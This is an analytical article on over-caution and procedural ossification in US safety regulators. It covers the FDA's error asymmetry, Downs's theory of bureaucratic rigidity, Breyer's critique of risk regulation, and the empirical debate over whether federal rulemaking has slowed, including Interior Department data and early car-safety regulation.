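# Over-caution and procedural ossification in safety regulators

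## What over-caution and procedural ossification are, and why regulators drift into them

A safety regulator is a public body that restricts activities to prevent harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and other agencies write safety standards for cars and workplaces. Much of the public anger at such bodies is about harm they failed to prevent. But critics have also complained for decades that regulators refuse or delay worthwhile things, or that their procedures become so burdensome that they can no longer write or revise their own rules. This complaint is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because an institution that guarded against an AI catastrophe would be a safety regulator too and might develop the same problems.

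Most of the evidence comes from American agencies, which work roughly as follows. Congress creates an agency by statute and sets the limits of its power. The agency fills in the detail with rules that bind a whole industry, usually through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Some statutes also set up approval regulation, under which nobody may use a product until the regulator has judged the evidence and approved it. Under these statutes, the agency also decides applications one by one and grants licences. Companies and campaign groups can challenge rules and licences in court, where judges may apply hard-look review, a close examination of whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. Congress also controls the agency's budget. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes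 this arrangement as a principal-agent problem, meaning that the elected branches must rely on an agent whose power they need but also have to restrain.

### Three faults that go by one name

Over-caution is a fault in individual decisions. A regulator is over-cautious when it refuses, delays or burdens an activity whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. For example, an agency is over-cautious if it holds back a good vaccine for two more years of trials when it already had enough trial evidence to decide, even if its forms are short and its staff work quickly.

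The regulatory ratchet is the claim that an agency adds safety requirements after each scare and almost never removes any. Each addition may have been sensible at the time. The problem is the failure to remove old requirements, which is also common well outside safety law. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes obsolete processes and reporting duties that stay in American state law for decades, so many that the researchers built an AI tool to look for them in 500 million words of statute.

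Procedural ossification is the build-up of required steps until an agency can make or change rules only slowly, or stops trying. It can leave the public with too little protection, contrary to the familiar picture of the overbearing regulator. Suppose an agency long ago set the limit for a solvent in workplace air at 100 units, and newer studies put the safe level near 10. To change the limit, the agency must commission analyses, publish a proposal, answer the comments and then win in court. Workers breathe the solvent at the old limit for as long as that takes, perhaps ten years, or indefinitely if the agency decides the process is too burdensome and gives up.

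Ossification keeps existing rules in place, so its effect depends largely on what the law allows by default. Where an activity is legal until a rule forbids it, an agency that cannot write rules leaves people exposed to hazards and can look negligent. Under approval regulation, a product is prohibited until the agency approves it. An agency that cannot write a workable route to approval for a new kind of product therefore keeps it off the market, whatever its officials think of it, and can look obstructive.

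Scholars dispute both how far US federal rulemaking has ossified and how much procedure explains government failure in general. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, attributes failures in areas such as the Covid response and the building of green infrastructure to a decline in state capacity, the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals. An essay in American Affairs describes excessive procedure as the popular explanation for that decline in the United States, but expresses doubts about it. It notes that Franklin Roosevelt's Treasury had itemised records of hundreds of thousands of projects, down to the individual cheques, and that politicians today have nothing as good. This does not fit well with the view that procedure has kept growing, since more procedure should at least have produced good records.

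### Two errors and a threshold

A regulator can err by approving something harmful (a false approval) or by refusing something worth having (a false refusal). Writers on medicines often call these Type I and Type II errors, terms borrowed from statistics. *Drug Evaluations*, a paper on American drug testing, claims that the system puts enormous stress on avoiding false approvals and largely ignores false refusals.

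To see what ignoring them would cost, take a product that turns out harmful with probability p. If it is harmless, approval brings a benefit B. If it is harmful, approval brings a harm H. Refusal brings nothing either way. The expected value of approval is then

(1 − p) × B − p × H,

which is positive as long as p is below B/(B + H). That fraction is the threshold: the highest probability of harm at which approval still makes sense. If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, so that H = 9B, the threshold is 1/10. The regulator should approve anything with less than a 10% chance of proving harmful.

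If the regulator counts the harm in full but only a tenth of the benefit that people forgo when it refuses, it will act as if the benefit were 0.1B, and its threshold falls to 0.1B/(0.1B + 9B), or about 1.1%. It will then refuse products with a chance of harm between 1.1% and 10%, even though their expected value is positive. A product with a 5% chance of harm, for example, has an expected value of 0.95B − 0.45B, which is half of its full benefit. The regulator can turn it down without being mistaken about the facts, lazy or ill-willed.

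The usual explanation for why regulators become over-cautious is blame. If an approved drug kills people, journalists can find the victims and a committee can ask which official signed the approval, but nobody can identify the people a refused drug would have saved, because they appear only as a difference between two death rates. A column in Reason, a libertarian magazine, imagines a headline about an approved drug that killed a pregnant woman and observes that deaths from refusal produce no headline. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes a former FDA commissioner, Frank Young, who called his agency "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit". It also quotes Senator Charles Grassley, whose committee had just held hearings on the agency, telling the FDA that public health and safety must be its only concern. Officials who hear that from their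 overseers will reasonably conclude that approving a harmful drug is the error that can end a career.

Regulators also learn more about false approvals than about false refusals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on a website critical of the agency, calls false approvals self-correcting because once people use the product, its harm shows up and the regulator can withdraw it. After a false refusal, nobody uses the product, so nobody learns that it was good. If the agency adjusts after each mistake it hears about, its requirements will tighten over the years, and this is probably the simplest way that lopsided blame leads to ever stricter rules.

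Most writers who press this argument campaign for lighter regulation, and their work is best read with that in mind, but the argument also has support from elsewhere. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, accept that the FDA weighs risks against benefits, but find that it places far too much emphasis on errors of commission (harm from what it allowed) compared with errors of omission. They attribute this partly to behavioural biases in the handling of uncertainty and say that the wish to avoid blame makes it worse, so on their account removing the blame would not remove the whole bias.

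This argument does not establish how large the effect is. The tenth in the example is an invented number, and regulators also face pressure to approve drugs. The company that made the refused drug knows what it lost, and a patient with a fatal cancer who is waiting for a particular treatment is identifiable and can testify. The same Reason column reports that the Clinton administration had just overruled the FDA to speed cancer drugs to market, which suggests that false refusals carry some political weight. The asymmetry should be strongest where the people who would benefit do not know who they are, and weaker where they are already ill and organised.

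In rulemaking, the logic of visible and invisible victims can even reverse and predict too little protection. A rule that limits a pollutant saves people whom nobody will ever identify, while the factories that pay for it are few and know exactly what it costs them. The blame argument is strongest for approval regulation, where a product cannot reach the public until the agency approves it.

### How bureaus stiffen

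Blame explains why an official might refuse too much, but not why a whole organisation becomes slow. The classic account of that slowness comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who developed a theory of bureaus, meaning large organisations that do not sell their output on a market. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) set out the main hypotheses, and he presented the full theory in a book three years later.

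Downs assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. Some are "climbers", who want more power, income and prestige. Others are "conservers", who want to keep what they have and so dislike change. Still others are loyal to a policy, to an organisation or to the nation. Whatever the mix, officials distort what they report upwards and reinterpret the orders that come down, and these distortions tend to accumulate when there are many levels. The bureau has no sales figures, so its heads cannot check its work against profit. They respond with extensive rules, and with extra channels that bypass the middle of the hierarchy. Downs adds that heads of bureaus dread thorough outside investigations and will go to great lengths not to attract one, because they know how much goes on beneath them that makes no sense in terms of the bureau's formal goals.

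He argues that much of the resulting behaviour is rational. Changing how a large organisation works takes a lot of effort, so it is sensible to resist most proposals for change, and rules are an easy way to coordinate people who cannot all talk to each other. He thinks that as bureaus age, they become more efficient, accumulate rules, widen their scope, and begin to put maintaining their own structure ahead of performing their function well.

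Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, described this development as a "rigidity cycle". As a bureau grows, its heads lose sight of what it does and add rules and reports to regain control. The rules make the bureau slow, above all at anything new. When a task comes up that is both urgent and unfamiliar, superiors who cannot wait for the old bureau set up a new one outside it, free of its procedures. The new bureau works quickly for a while, but as it grows, its heads lose sight of its work and add rules again. The old bureau generally survives alongside it, since in Downs's view bureaus rarely die. One of the "laws" in the 1964 paper similarly holds that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

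For safety regulators, the important step is when superiors stop trying to repair a rigid agency and bypass it instead. The agency may then lose its role without anyone deciding that its work was not worth doing.

Downs's account is best read as describing a mechanism that can operate but may not. The 1964 paper lists hypotheses and, as Downs says, leaves out the explanatory material. Later attempts to define the pattern ran into trouble. Bassein and Schulman (1985), in *Modelling the growth (and decline) of federal agencies and programs*, reviewed the "life-cycle" models, in which agencies begin flexible and keen and end rule-bound. They found the intermediate stages vague and saw no objective measure for placing a given agency in one of them. The models also did not say how long a stage should last, and some agencies did not fit them. The old Atomic Energy Commission seemed to be controlled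 by its industry from the start, while the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission went through something like a renewal when they were already old. The claim that old bureaus do not die is no better supported. The National Academies repeat it and give a plausible reason, that some interest group or elected official will always resist a closure. But *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a paper on how politicians decide to close agencies, remarks that the claim had never been properly tested.

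*Bureaucracy vs. Democracy*, a Columbia University working paper, makes a legal version of the same argument, with more emphasis on the wish to avoid error. It argues that modern law fixes choices in advance to keep fallible officials from making mistakes, and that the resulting rigidity causes much greater mistakes. That comparison is an assertion. Testing it would require counting the favouritism and careless decisions that fixed rules prevent, as well as the mistakes they cause.

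### The last 10 percent

In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who soon afterwards joined the Supreme Court, partly blamed tunnel vision for the poor returns from American efforts to reduce health risks. This cause depends on neither fear nor size. He argued that an agency with a single mission pursues it without regard to competing values, and so tries to remove the last 10 percent of a problem even where, in one reviewer's summary, the benefits are minimal in relation to the costs.

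A hypothetical example shows how a conscientious agency can become over-cautious. Suppose that cleaning up the first 90% of a pollutant costs $10 million and prevents nine deaths, while cleaning up the last 10% costs $50 million and prevents one. The whole programme costs $6 million per death prevented, which many governments would think reasonable, but the last step costs $50 million to prevent a single death. An agency that looks at the programme as a whole, or only at the remaining pollutant, has no reason to notice this difference. In reactor regulation, whether a further reduction is worth its cost depends on the meaning of "reasonably" in ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

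Breyer named two companion problems. Agencies choose which risks to tackle more or less at random, and different agencies put different values on a life. They also overlook risks that their own rules create. A review in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* retells his example of sewage rules that would save one life every five years but gave operators a reason to burn the waste instead, which would cause two additional cancer deaths a year, or ten over the same five years. The rules fail by the agency's own standard, however one values money. Over-caution was only part of what worried Breyer, who saw the same government spend massively on some risks and neglect others.

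The reviewers were less sure about Breyer's remedy, a new independent body with enough prestige and authority to bring order to the whole field. One doubted that a team of technocrats, however brilliant, could neutralise the interest groups involved. The proposal also fits a pattern Downs described, in which a new organisation is created to control the existing ones. A more hostile review questioned the diagnosis itself. It argued that the mixture of public feeling, congressional action and agency method that Breyer called a vicious circle might be the best response to what society wants. If people want the last 10 percent removed and are willing to pay for it, an agency that removes it is doing as it should. This objection does not apply to the sewage example, but it may apply to many of the cases in which an agency merely paid a high price for safety.

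### When strictness is right

Under the threshold formula, B/(B + H), a regulator that feels only a tenth of the benefit stops approving at 1.1%. A regulator that counts everything correctly stops at the same point if the harm is 90 times the benefit, because B/(B + 90B) is also 1.1%. An outsider who sees only the refusals cannot tell the two apart. If the harm is 9,999 times the benefit, the right threshold is one in ten thousand, and a regulator that turned down nearly every uncertain proposal would be doing its job. Anyone who calls an agency over-cautious is therefore assuming something about the size of H, and ought to state that assumption.

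The case for caution is stronger when harm is irreversible. The claim that false approvals correct themselves assumes that the harm is survivable and that someone can withdraw the product. An agency can recall a drug, but nobody can recall an organism that has spread. A refusal usually leaves the option of approving next year. The risk of a rare disaster is also hard to judge from experience. Suppose one plant has a serious accident once in 50 years on average, and another once in 500. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 82% at the first plant and 98% at the second, so a clean decade does little to distinguish them. A firm may sincerely cite such a record as proof of safety, but it is weak evidence.

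This defence only works with some estimate of p, because otherwise a large enough imagined harm would justify refusing anything. Refusal is also not always the safer choice. Delaying a protective product, such as a vaccine in an epidemic, can itself cause vast and irreversible harm.

Regulated firms use "over-caution" to describe rules they dislike, and they would rather talk about patients or progress than about their own compliance costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is a free-market campaign group and would likely object to strict approval whatever the balance of errors. These interests make complaints poor evidence of over-caution, even in large numbers, though the complaints may still be true and the reasoning about blame is sound whoever offers it.

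### Telling over-caution from other kinds of delay

Better evidence of over-caution starts with a breakdown of where the time went. If an application took 48 months, for example, it might have spent 12 waiting for a free reviewer and 20 back with the applicant, who had left out data. The remaining 16 would be active review, half of it spent on a further study that the agency demanded. Only the eight months for that study might reflect over-caution. The wait for a reviewer is due to understaffing, and the 20 months are due to a poor application, though the agency is responsible for some of that delay if it never made clear what it wanted. A critic who cites the full 48 months as over-caution fails to separate these causes.

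Changes in staffing are a natural test of why an agency is slow. If it hires more reviewers and its decisions come faster, while its standards and approval rate stay the same, the earlier delay was mostly due to a shortage of staff. If the new reviewers ask for more studies and decisions come no faster, the problem is what the agency demands.

Testing the threshold requires knowing what happened to the products the agency refused, which is sometimes possible because another country approved them. With harm at nine times the benefit, suppose that 200 products refused by one regulator went on sale elsewhere, and that six of them, or 3%, proved harmful. The refusals then fall in the band between 1.1% and 10%, which supports the charge of over-caution. If 30 had proved harmful, or 15%, the regulator was right to refuse them. The comparison slightly favours the critic's case, because the foreign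 regulator will have approved the safer products among those refused. It should also rest only on what the first regulator could have known when it decided.

Showing that a regulator's requirements ratchet upward requires counting how many it removes. A growing list of requirements proves little, since the hazards may have grown too or the technology may have become more complicated. A requirement that stays in force after its original reason has gone is a stronger sign, as is extra evidence that the agency has demanded for years but that has never changed a decision. Even then, a check that almost never catches anything can be worth keeping if what it would catch is bad enough.

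An over-cautious agency should find it easy to add a restriction and hard to lift one. An ossified agency is slow at both, and it often turns to non-rule rulemaking, making policy through guidance, recalls or enforcement because the proper route takes too long. Bassein and Schulman's main complaint about the life-cycle models also applies to ossification. Analysts inferred from an agency's decisions that it must have reached the last stage of its life, then used that stage to explain the decisions. Declaring an agency ossified because it issues few rules repeats the mistake, since its leaders, or the president who appointed them, may have wanted none. To show that procedure is the cause, one has to measure the procedure separately, by the steps a rule must pass through and the time each takes, and then find that output fell after the steps increased.

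## US federal rulemaking: is it ossified?

The word "ossification" entered American administrative law in 1990, at a Duke University symposium on the first twenty years of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Donald Elliott, a law professor who served as the agency's general counsel, used it to describe the slowing of rulemaking. He later told Yackee and Yackee (*Testing the Ossification Thesis*, 2012) that he had probably chosen a medical metaphor because his wife was in medical school at the time.

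McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, developed the remark into a thesis in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had burdened rulemaking so heavily that agencies were starting to look for ways around it. He expected agencies to fail to regulate, regulate late, abandon proposals halfway, or regulate by improper means. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported in *Improving the Environment for Agency Rulemaking* (1993) that informed observers agreed rulemaking had become slower and less effective. It also blamed the agencies' own increasingly complex management.

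Unlike most critics of over-caution, McGarity wanted more regulation. He is a past president of the Center for Progressive Reform, and he objects that statutes meant to protect workers and consumers are not being carried out.

### How the procedure grew

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which established notice-and-comment rulemaking, requires little of an agency. For instance, an agency need only give a "concise general statement" of a final rule's basis and purpose. For a while agencies took this literally. When the National Park Service issued a final rule for two Utah parks in 1959, it declared in one sentence that it had considered all relevant matters, without saying whether anyone had raised any.

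Most scholars who accept the ossification thesis mainly blame the courts. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, developed hard-look review in the early 1970s, and the Supreme Court endorsed a version of it in the State Farm case of 1983. Judges began to expect agencies to explain each rule in detail, give reasons for any departure from past policy, and show that they had considered alternatives. If the explanation falls short, the court can strike the rule down or send it back to the agency.

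Opponents of a rule can exploit these demands by hiring consultants to find fault with every technical detail, since the agency has to answer each substantive point. Officials fear that a court will send back the entire rule over one unanswered comment, as McGarity (2013) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*. Courts also object when the proposal did not foreshadow the final rule or disclose the data behind it. Agencies therefore do much of their work before they publish anything, and the public comments when officials have the least room to change the rule. Elliott himself compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that happens elsewhere.

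Presidents added economic analysis and central review to rulemaking. Gerald Ford's administration examined the economic impact of proposed rules, and agencies deferred, revised or abandoned some of them as a result, according to the Cato Institute's *Regulatory Process Reform*. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered executive agencies to submit their rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and to formally compare the costs and benefits of major rules. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order but kept the review for significant rules (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

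The wait for OMB is usually short. Its reviews of proposals averaged 44 days under Reagan and 48 under George H. W. Bush. Preparing for the review takes longer. McGarity estimated that a single analysis can cost $2 million or more and takes at least a year of one person's work. Officials also cannot be sure early on that OMB will accept their chosen solution, which gives them a reason not to start a rulemaking.

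Congress also requires agencies to study the effects of many rules on small businesses, and since 1996 companies have been able to challenge the lack of such a study in court. Other statutes require agencies to estimate the costs that rules impose on state governments and private firms, and to get OMB approval for any form the public has to fill in. One agency in the Interior Department employed someone full-time to handle those approvals, although officials there said OMB almost never refused one.

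### Ways round the procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretations of existing law and general statements of policy from notice and comment. Neither is supposed to bind anyone, but a company that depends on an agency's goodwill will often comply rather than sue, so officials can get much of the effect of a rule without the work of making one.

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in a 1995 article that an agency will seldom write a rule if doing so takes five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and courts uphold only half of such rules. If each rule takes 20,000 hours, the agency spends an average of 40,000 hours for every rule that courts uphold, while a guidance document might take a few hundred.

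McGarity gives several examples of this non-rule rulemaking. The Federal Trade Commission makes policy through individual enforcement cases and rarely writes a rule unless Congress orders it to, and the car-safety agency has come to rely largely on recalls. Other agencies issue "interim final" rules, which take effect at once, and promise to consider comments afterwards. Nothing forces these agencies to finish the process, and some interim rules become permanent. An agency that works in these ways may regulate as much as it did before, but companies get less warning and the public has fewer chances to object.

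It is harder to show that agencies have moved to these devices on a large scale. The examples that scholars collected in the early 1990s came mostly from cases in which a court had found an agency doing so. Connor Raso made the first large count, comparing guidance documents with rules at five agencies between 1996 and 2006, and found about one significant guidance document for every twelve or thirteen rules. His count misses any guidance that agencies did not post on their websites. Even so, the ratio is hard to reconcile with a wholesale shift away from rulemaking.

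### What happens to rules in court

Pierce's argument also depends on how often agencies lose and how serious the consequences are for them. He put the loss rate at 50 to 60 percent. Patricia Wald, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, estimated that her court sent back only 22 percent of the agency decisions it reviewed.

In a 2000 article, William Jordan, another law professor, traced what happened to every rule that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In only five of the 61 cases, the agency recovered none of its policy. In the others it recovered at least part, usually by explaining the rule better, and often fairly quickly. Combining his result with Wald's rate suggests that courts permanently defeat about 2 percent of challenged rules (22% × 5/61). This estimate is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same decisions, but the share is far below half.

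Jordan's work weakens the claim that courts destroy rules, but it does not measure how much effort agencies put into avoiding defeat. If officials take four years to build a record that survives judicial review, a count of court defeats does not include that effort. It also omits rules that officials dropped because they feared a lawsuit. That fear has some basis. Phillips and Moffa (2026) describe how the Securities and Exchange Commission lost a case over its rule on share repurchases, and remark that agencies across the government lose such challenges "all the time".

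### How long rules take

Agencies announce when they propose a rule but not when they began work on it, so the early stages are hard to time. In one of the first attempts, published in 1992, political scientists Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules and found that the whole process took about three years on average. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. These took an average of four years to reach the proposal stage and another year and a half to become final. The agency then kept changing many of them for years in response to petitions and lawsuits.

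Environmental rules evidently take years, but that doesn't necessarily mean the process has ossified. The rules may be difficult to write, and neither study includes an earlier period for comparison.

Yackee and Yackee, a law professor and a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to isolate the effect of procedure in two ways. Their first study, published in 2010, covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. To test whether added steps cause delay, they compared proposals that had to go through OMB review or a small-business analysis with proposals that needed neither. The proposals with added steps did not take significantly longer to finish, and some procedural constraints were associated with faster completion.

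One likely reason is that presidents and members of Congress impose scrutiny on the rules they care about, and officials then work on those rules first. The effect of the procedure itself is therefore uncertain, because the extra steps might slow down a high-priority rule even if it still finishes sooner than a neglected one. The data also begin in 1983, after ossification had supposedly set in.

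### The Interior Department before and after

The Yackees' second study went back to 1950. They chose the Department of the Interior, which looks after federal land, wildlife, national parks and relations with Native American tribes, because its main rule-writing agencies had existed throughout the period. EPA and many of the other safety regulators date from around 1970, so they have no earlier period to compare. The Yackees matched 2,792 proposals to 2,718 final rules and set the dividing line between the earlier and later periods at the end of 1975.

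| Interior Department | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final | about 89% | about 88% |
| Final within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average words in a Park Service final rule | 849 | 4,014 |

The percentages for speed leave out proposals that the department never finished.

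The Interior Department's output rose by about half, contrary to the ossification thesis, but most of the increase came from one statute. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made the Fish and Wildlife Service responsible for deciding which species to protect, and the Service went from 18 proposed rules a year to 50. Roughly 34 of the 50 concerned endangered species, while its other proposals stayed at about 16 a year. Proposals across the department rose by only 39 a year. A new office for surface mining added about ten, so Interior proposed slightly fewer rules on its older business than before. These figures show that the department could take on a large new task when Congress ordered it to, but they are weaker evidence that officials kept writing rules as readily when the choice was theirs.

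The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Park Service both wrote fewer rules in the later period. The Yackees point out that the agencies' budgets had fallen and that Congress was paying them less attention. They admit that some of these explanations are speculative, but a decline that follows a budget cut is poor evidence that procedure was the cause.

The evidence for ossification is strongest on delay. The share of rules that the Interior Department finished within 200 days fell by half. The Yackees accept that rulemaking slowed but question whether it became too slow. They take their standard from McGarity, who contrasted the one or two years that the Federal Trade Commission needed for a rule in the 1960s with the five years that a rule might take by the 1990s. At Interior, 17 rules took five years or more, under 1 percent of the total.

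Some of the extra time also went into better explanations. When the Park Service restricted signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, in 1986, it used nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer the comments, compared with the single sentence of 1959.

The Yackees found no sign that Interior had replaced rules with other policy tools. They counted regulations issued without comment, press releases from the Fish and Wildlife Service, published legal opinions, and orders by the Secretary of the Interior, and found no lasting increase in any of them after 1975. Their count would miss unpublished manuals or phone calls to companies. But the Yackees also interviewed eleven Interior officials in 2010, and none thought guidance could substitute for a rule, mainly because courts deferred more to rules that had gone through public comment. The Supreme Court ended much of that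 deference in 2024, which weakened this reason for preferring rules.

### Pierce's reply

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, admires the study as scholarship but argues that it tests the wrong claim. He thinks ossification affects controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly those the White House calls economically significant because they have an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. Agencies issue about a hundred of these a year, among thousands of routine ones. He concedes that supporters of the ossification thesis, himself included, have often stated it too broadly.

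This is a strong objection to relying on totals. A department that finished 95 routine rules in six months each and five important ones in eight years each would average under eleven months per rule and finish 95 percent of its rules within a year, even though every important rule was badly delayed. There may be a similar pattern at Interior. In the later period, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of its endangered-species rules, which raise harder scientific questions and face more political opposition.

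McGarity narrowed his claim too. He told the senators that the process works reasonably well for routine rules and even for many "major" ones, but fails for those on which industry is prepared to spend heavily. The two main defenders of the thesis therefore differ on which rules it covers. McGarity's version also risks being true by definition, because a rule that opponents fight with all their resources will probably be slow under any procedure that lets them fight. And the Yackees' 2010 study had already found no greater delay for economically significant rules, although it measured only from the proposal onwards.

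Pierce also objects to that starting point. He argues that if EPA's toxic-air rules spent more than twice as long in preparation as in the public stage, then most Interior rules really took six to eight years instead of two. The extrapolation is doubtful. Most of Interior's later rules took less than a year after the proposal, so the same ratio would give less than four years in total, and there is no reason to think that a rule about hunting in a wildlife refuge needs as much preparation as one about toxic emissions. But Pierce is right, as the Yackees themselves say, that leaving out the preparation period could hide growing delay, since hard-look review gives agencies a reason to do more of their work before the proposal.

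He also rejects the choice of periods. He says that the courts had begun to burden rulemaking before 1975, and that two Supreme Court decisions, in 1973 and 1978, removed some of that burden by stopping lower courts from demanding trial-like hearings. He would rather compare the years before and after 1906, when Congress first gave an agency mandatory procedures and told courts to review its decisions. His example from the earlier era is a board of steamboat inspectors that Congress created in 1852. Its decisions were not subject to judicial review, and it helped cut boiler explosions by 80 percent within five years.

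The steamboat board is a striking success, but it is only one case, and nobody has compared it with the careless or corrupt decisions that other unreviewed boards may have made. The complaint about using 1975 as the dividing line is also awkward for Pierce's side, because McGarity's 1992 article dated ossification to the previous fifteen years, almost exactly where the Yackees drew their line. Pierce calls the change in speed between the two periods relatively small, even though it is the study's best evidence for his position.

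Pierce proposes using the deadlines that Congress writes into statutes to judge whether rulemaking takes too long. A 1985 study found that EPA had met only 17 percent of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. An advantage of this baseline is that elected politicians chose it. Some deadlines were never realistic, however. Congress told Interior's new surface-mining office to build a complicated scheme with the states in a very short time, and the office missed its dates. An agency can also miss a deadline because it lacks staff or because its leaders do not want the rule. The 17 percent figure is good evidence that EPA delivered much less than Congress had ordered, but we cannot tell from it how much of the shortfall was due to procedure.

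### Rules that nobody proposed

All these counts include only rules that were at least proposed. If officials never began work on a new standard because of its cost, neither the number of rules nor the completion rate would show the loss. The completion rate might even rise, because the agency would propose only rules it was confident of finishing.

McGarity told the Yackees he was arguing that rulemaking is worse than it should be, not that it has gotten worse. They replied in print that this claim may be impossible to test. They did look for signs that demand for rules had outgrown supply, using a political scientist's measure of how much government the public wanted. The public mood was more conservative in 1990 than in the 1960s, so voters at least were not calling for far more rules than the Interior Department produced. But a general measure of public opinion cannot show whether a particular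 mine, for example, needed a standard it never got.

McGarity observes that nearly every president since Carter has ordered agencies to review their existing rules, and that agencies resist because changing a rule means repeating the whole procedure. EPA must reconsider its air-quality standards every five years but has rarely done so without a lawsuit to force it. On this account, requirements accumulate (the "regulatory ratchet") because removing them takes so much work, even if nobody at the agency is especially cautious. How far finished rules stay fixed is open to dispute. *Dynamic Rulemaking* criticises the "static view" of rulemaking and says textbooks largely ignore revision. EPA also kept amending its toxic-air rules for years, which fits poorly with the idea that a finished rule is frozen.

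This evidence gives little support to the broad claim that federal rulemaking has broken down. Interior slowed down, but it kept writing rules and finished nearly nine in ten of those it proposed, and agencies generally recovered from defeats in court. The narrower claim, that costly and contested rules suffer severe delay, remains plausible, but it rests mainly on case studies and on EPA's long timetables and missed deadlines. Pierce acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had measured the total time and staff effort behind a large sample of economically significant rules, and he called this a major gap. Until someone fills that gap, the size of the delay and the share of it that procedure causes will remain uncertain. Such rules are few, but delays to them still matter because they have the largest effects.

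### Whether the burden is worth bearing

Some writers think slow rulemaking is good. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a defence of it called "Embracing Ossification". One argument for slow rulemaking is that a rule that is hard to make is also hard to undo, so companies can plan around it. McGarity partly concedes this when he complains that informal guidance may be too impermanent to support large investments.

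Another argument is that procedure catches mistakes. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, goes beyond defending the present system and calls for a fresh look at formal rulemaking, in which an agency holds something like a trial. It argues that, for some rules, getting the answer right could easily justify the delay. But in the best-known example, which began in 1959, the Food and Drug Administration took more than ten years to decide what proportion of peanut butter must be peanuts. The proceeding produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. Few would say the result justified the effort, though the procedure was not the only cause of the delay, because the agency did not consider the matter urgent.

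The constitutional argument for rulemaking procedure is harder to dismiss. *Rulemaking Then and Now* notes that the modest requirements of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act were meant for agencies with much less lawmaking power than Congress later gave them. If Congress delegates broad authority and courts do not seriously limit the delegation, rulemaking procedure becomes one of the few remaining checks on unelected officials. Anyone who proposes lightening the procedure should explain what would replace it as a check.

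In "The Procedure Fetish", an essay in the American Constitution Society's *Rethinking Admin Law* (2019), University of Michigan law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that procedure does less than lawyers suppose to make agencies legitimate and protect them from capture by special interests, and that it sometimes makes matters worse. In his view, every extra step favours whoever can afford to contest it, and an agency that cannot deliver what the public wants loses legitimacy however carefully it has consulted.

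Bagley and the defenders of procedure largely agree that the added steps slow agencies down. They disagree about how much harm agencies would do without those steps, and there is little evidence on that question. The studies count rules and the days taken to issue them, but none measures whether the longer process produced better rules.

Slow procedure may not restrain power if officials in a hurry can go around it. During the 2008 financial crisis, according to Pierce, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve rescued the banks by searching for old statutes that let them act without mandatory procedures or judicial review. Downs predicted this response to tasks that are both urgent and unfamiliar. Kovacs (2018) argues more generally that demanding judicial rules have left agencies unable to respond in time to elections and new circumstances, so presidents increasingly make the key decisions themselves.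 Presidents have many other reasons to want control, so procedure is unlikely to be the whole cause. But if Kovacs is even partly right, courts that set out to restrain officials have helped move power to the White House, which the Administrative Procedure Act was designed to keep in check.

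## Car safety and workplace safety: agencies that wrote fewer rules

Around 1970, Congress created two agencies to write the kind of costly, contested rules that Pierce thinks ossification affects most. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets them for nearly all American workplaces. Both later wrote far fewer major standards than they had at first. Studying a single agency lets researchers follow particular rules from proposal to court and see where they stalled, which they cannot do with totals for a whole department.

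### Standards for cars that nobody had built

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. Most people then assumed that safety did not sell cars, so the Act let the new agency require manufacturers to develop equipment they would not have developed otherwise. Each standard had to be practicable, be stated in objective terms and meet a need for safety. The agency could also order recalls of defective vehicles, but Congress expected little from that power because equipment failure caused only a tiny share of accidents.

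By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major standards and was relying on recalls. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw and Washington lawyer David Harfst attributed this reversal to American "legal culture". By this they meant the combined signals from courts, Congress and the president about what an agency may legitimately do. They restated and extended their account in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017).

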